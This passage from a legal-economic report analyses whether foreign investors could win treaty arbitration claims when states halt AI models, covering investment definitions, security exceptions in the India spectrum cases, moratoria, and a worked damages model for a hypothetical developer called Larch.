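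Most treaties protect "every kind of asset" or give a long list of examples, which usually includes shares, loans, buildings, contracts and intellectual property. A few treaties, such as the one between Canada and Peru, have closed lists that could leave out newer kinds of asset. ICSID tribunals also often ask whether the investor contributed money or assets, took a risk, committed itself for some time and helped the host state's economy. A data centre should pass this test easily, but a one-month cloud subscription would not.

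The investment must also be in the state that ordered the halt, which is harder to show for a company that works over the internet. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug company had done preparatory work in Canada to meet US rules. The tribunal held that the company was only exporting to the United States, not investing there. In *SGS v. Philippines*, a liaison office with several employees was a sufficient connection, although the company did most of its work abroad. Lightfoot and colleagues conclude that local servers, customers, revenue or contracts may each help, but that a company with no local presence might count as a trader rather than an investor.

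| Asset | Is it an investment? | Where is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a developer | yes, under most treaties | where the developer is |
| Loans to a developer | often, but some treaties exclude certain debts | usually where the borrower is |
| Data centres and chips | yes | where they stand |
| Model weights | probably, as intellectual property, but untested | clearest if a local company or server holds them |
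| Long cloud contracts | often | depends on the customer and where the work is done |
| Subscriptions sold from abroad | probably only trade | probably outside the host state |
| User data | unsettled | unsettled |

The entry on data may change because the tribunal in *Einarsson v. Canada* may have to decide whether data can be a protected investment. Shareholders of a survey company say that Canada disclosed the company's seismic data without paying.

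The location rule excludes many of the people a US halt would hurt. The June 2026 order cut off customers around the world, but paying to use a model from abroad is not an investment in the United States. A French company that built its software on the model would have no claim either, because its investment is in France. The tribunal in *Bayview v. Mexico* rejected a similar claim by Americans whose investments were entirely in the United States.

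Location also limits what a US developer could recover from another state. If Korea banned its model, the developer would still have the weights and its customers elsewhere, so it would lose only its Korean business. A foreign data-centre owner may lose even less, and so have little to claim, if its tenant must keep paying rent during a halt or if it can let the building to someone else.

### When a state may judge its own security needs

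Many treaties have a clause on essential security interests. If it applies, the treaty's other promises do not, and the state owes nothing under the treaty, even for an expropriation. The wording determines how far arbitrators can check the state's judgement. *Investment Arbitrators Weigh In on GATT Article XXI* (2018) quotes the usual rule that a state is the judge of its own needs only if the treaty specifically says so, typically by covering whatever the state "considers necessary". The US-Korean agreement uses that phrase, and a footnote requires the tribunal to accept the defence once a government invokes it. A Korean investor would therefore have almost no chance of winning a treaty claim over a halt that the US government defended on security grounds.

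Two cases against India show what can happen when the arbitrators do have a say. In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to a company called Devas for high-speed internet services, according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018). The Indian military wanted spectrum in the same band. In mid-2010 newspapers suggested that Devas had got the spectrum improperly, and officials who feared a political scandal began looking for a way out of the contract. A cabinet committee annulled it in February 2011, citing the needs of defence, public utilities and society. Two groups of foreign investors then challenged the decision under different treaties.

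Three Mauritian shareholders of Devas relied on India's treaty with Mauritius, which exempts any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". Under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits*, India did not have to prove that the annulment was necessary, only that it related to truly essential security interests. The arbitrators gave India's judgement wide deference. They thought fear of a scandal probably explained the sudden hurry in 2010, but they gave more weight to the cabinet committee's formal decision and to evidence that the military had been asking for spectrum since 2004. They treated 60% of the measure as protected and the other 40% as an unlawful expropriation. IISD reports that India owed compensation for up to 40% of the investment's value.

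Deutsche Telekom, which held its stake through a Singaporean subsidiary, brought its claim under India's treaty with Germany. That treaty exempts restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security. The arbitrators asked whether the annulment was mainly aimed at security and objectively required, given any reasonable alternatives. India's own records showed that the armed forces had agreed at a meeting in December 2009 to explore other ways of meeting their needs, and there was no evidence that they had failed to find one. Officials had also justified the annulment by the railways' need to track trains and by contract terms that they thought favoured Devas. On this evidence, the tribunal rejected the security defence and found in December 2017 that India had breached its promise of fair treatment, as IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal*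 reports.

The difference in wording explains much of why the two results differed, though the arbitrators also read similar documents differently. Both tribunals noted that India had not called the senior officials behind the decision as witnesses. A government that halts an AI model for security reasons should make a record at the time of the threat and the alternatives it considered, and have someone who can testify about them.

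### Security or safety, one firm or all

Most security clauses would cover a halt meant to keep a model from helping attackers shut down a power grid. They probably would not cover a halt imposed because a model gives dangerous medical advice, since the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal held that a public interest alone is not an essential security interest. The state would then have to rely on a separate exception for public health, which some treaties have, or on the police powers doctrine, which is mainly a defense against expropriation claims. Fear that an AI system might escape human control could plausibly count as an essential security interest, but there is no ruling on this.

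A state without a suitable clause could plead necessury under customary international law. It would have to show that the halt was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. If the state based its ban on uncertain future dangers, it would have trouble showing that the peril was imminent, and developers would argue that milder measures were available, such as restricting certain users.

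A halt aimed at one firm is harder to defend. Quinn Emanuel, writing for investors, considers claims strongest where a state invokes security selectively or favours a domestic competitor. China's Huawei has a claim of this kind pending against Sweden, which excluded it from 5G networks. In 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop all operations there. Hikvision has threatened a treaty claim, according to White & Case. *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) suggests that investors who enter a country before it regulates AI may also claim that later rules frustrated their expectations. That argument looks weak without a specific promise from the state.

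Lightfoot and colleagues think tribunals may let states restrict AI that threatens security or lives, even while the risks are untested. But a general moratorium can breach a treaty if the government imposes it and then neglects it. Ontario suspended offshore wind development, citing scientific uncertainty, although the American company Windstream already had a contract to sell wind power. The tribunal found that the government had done little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the status of Windstream's project unclear. In 2016 it awarded Windstream C$25.2 million, even under NAFTA's minimum standard of treatment. A state that pauses AI training to study the danger should therefore carry out the study.

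The conditions a government sets for lifting a halt can give foreign investors a separate claim. Some newer trade agreements forbid governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over technology in return for permission to operate. A state that demanded a copy of a model's weights before it would lift a halt might breach such a rule even if the halt itself was lawful.

Very short halts seldom lead to claims. Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that Sri Lanka's week-long block on social media in 2019 would count as an expropriation. Uber gave Colombia notice of a claim over a ban on its service, but a court lifted the ban a few months later and Uber did not pursue arbitration.

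### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larch operates in a state whose treaty promises fair and equitable treatment. The treaty's security clause lets a tribunal review whether a measure was necessary. The state halts every developer equally for public safety reasons. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Larch's spending so far, beyond what it has earned | $10 billion |
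| Resale value of its chips and data centres | $3 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $5 billion |
| Yearly costs | $3 billion, of which $1 billion stops when sales stop |
| Money spent on a half-trained model | $800 million |
| Extra yearly profit that model would bring | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of idle staff and unused power during a training moratorium | $500 million |
| Income from renting out training chips during a training moratorium | $300 million |
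| Years of profit lost to a permanent ban | 10 |
| Discount rate | 15% |
| Share held by a foreign fund with a treaty | 30% |
| Share held by a foreign fund without a treaty | 10% |
| Chance that a tribunal has jurisdiction | 70% |
| Chance of liability if it does | 5% for the suspension, 15% for the moratorium, 25% for the ban |

During an 18-day suspension of all sales, Larch loses $247 million in revenue and saves $49 million in costs, so its lost profit is about $197 million. If a tribunal counts only wasted spending, the loss is the $99 million that Larch spent while it could sell nothing.

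*A one-year moratorium on training.* Larch can still sell its existing models, but the half-trained one is obsolete by the end of the year. The wasted spending is $1 billion: $800 million on that model plus $500 million in idle costs, less $300 million in rental income. To measure lost profits, a tribunal would add the $1.5 billion the new model would have earned to the $800 million needed to train a replacement, then subtract the rental income, for a total of $2 billion. This total excludes the idle costs because Larch would have paid them anyway.

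Under a permanent ban on training and sales, Larch's sunk costs are $10 billion less the $3 billion resale value, or $7 billion. Larch would have earned $3.5 billion a year with the new model. Ten years of that profit are worth about $17.6 billion today, which leaves a loss of about $14.6 billion after resale.

The foreign fund covered by a treaty claims 30% of each loss. Its expected award is that amount multiplied by the chance that the tribunal accepts jurisdiction and by the chance that it then finds the state liable.

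| Halt and method | Larch's loss | Fund's share | Combined chance | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension, wasted spending | $99 million | $30 million | 3.5% | $1 million |
| Suspension, lost profits | $197 million | $59 million | 3.5% | $2 million |
| Moratorium, wasted spending | $1,000 million | $300 million | 10.5% | $32 million |
| Moratorium, lost profits | $2,000 million | $600 million | 10.5% | $63 million |
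| Ban, sunk costs | $7,000 million | $2,100 million | 17.5% | $368 million |
| Ban, lost profits | $14,566 million | $4,370 million | 17.5% | $765 million |

On these assumptions the fund would not sue over the suspension, because a case would probably cost more than the expected award. Even a claim over the moratorium might not be worth bringing. If a tribunal counted only wasted spending, the expected award would be about the same as Eco Oro's costs in its case against Colombia.

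The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the $765 million estimate for the permanent ban. The lower and higher values are also assumptions.

| Input, with its starting value | Value that lowers the award | Expected award | Value that raises the award | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit with the new model, $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $238 million | $7 billion | $1,687 million |
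| Chance of liability, 25% | 5% | $153 million | 50% | $1,529 million |
| Treaty-protected share, 30% | 10% | $255 million | 60% | $1,529 million |
| Chance of jurisdiction, 70% | 30% | $328 million | 90% | $983 million |
| Years of lost profit, 10 | 5 | $458 million | 15 | $917 million |
| Discount rate, 15% | 25% | $499 million | 10% | $972 million |
| Resale value, $3 billion | $5 billion | $660 million | $1 billion | $870 million |

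The total depends most on the profit forecast, the chance of liability and the share of foreign ownership. The profit forecast is also the easiest to challenge, because few people could predict what a frontier developer will earn in ten years. A tribunal that refused to forecast profits would probably use sunk costs instead, which would cut the expected award by about half. The resale value of the chips has little effect on the total unless the tribunal uses sunk costs.

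The chance of liability depends mainly on the treaty's wording and the state's conduct. If the clause left the judgement to the state and the state invoked it, even 5% might be too high. If the state banned only Larch and offered little evidence of danger, 50% would be more reasonable. A tribunal might also treat 60% of the ban as protected, as in *Devas*, which would reduce the estimate to $306 million.

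If the fund won its full share of lost profits, the award would be about $4.4 billion. The other $10.2 billion of Larch's loss falls on its domestic owners and the foreign fund without a treaty, who would have to rely on domestic law. A finance ministry would repeat the calculation for each foreign lender and data-centre owner, leaving out any loss the first fund had already claimed.
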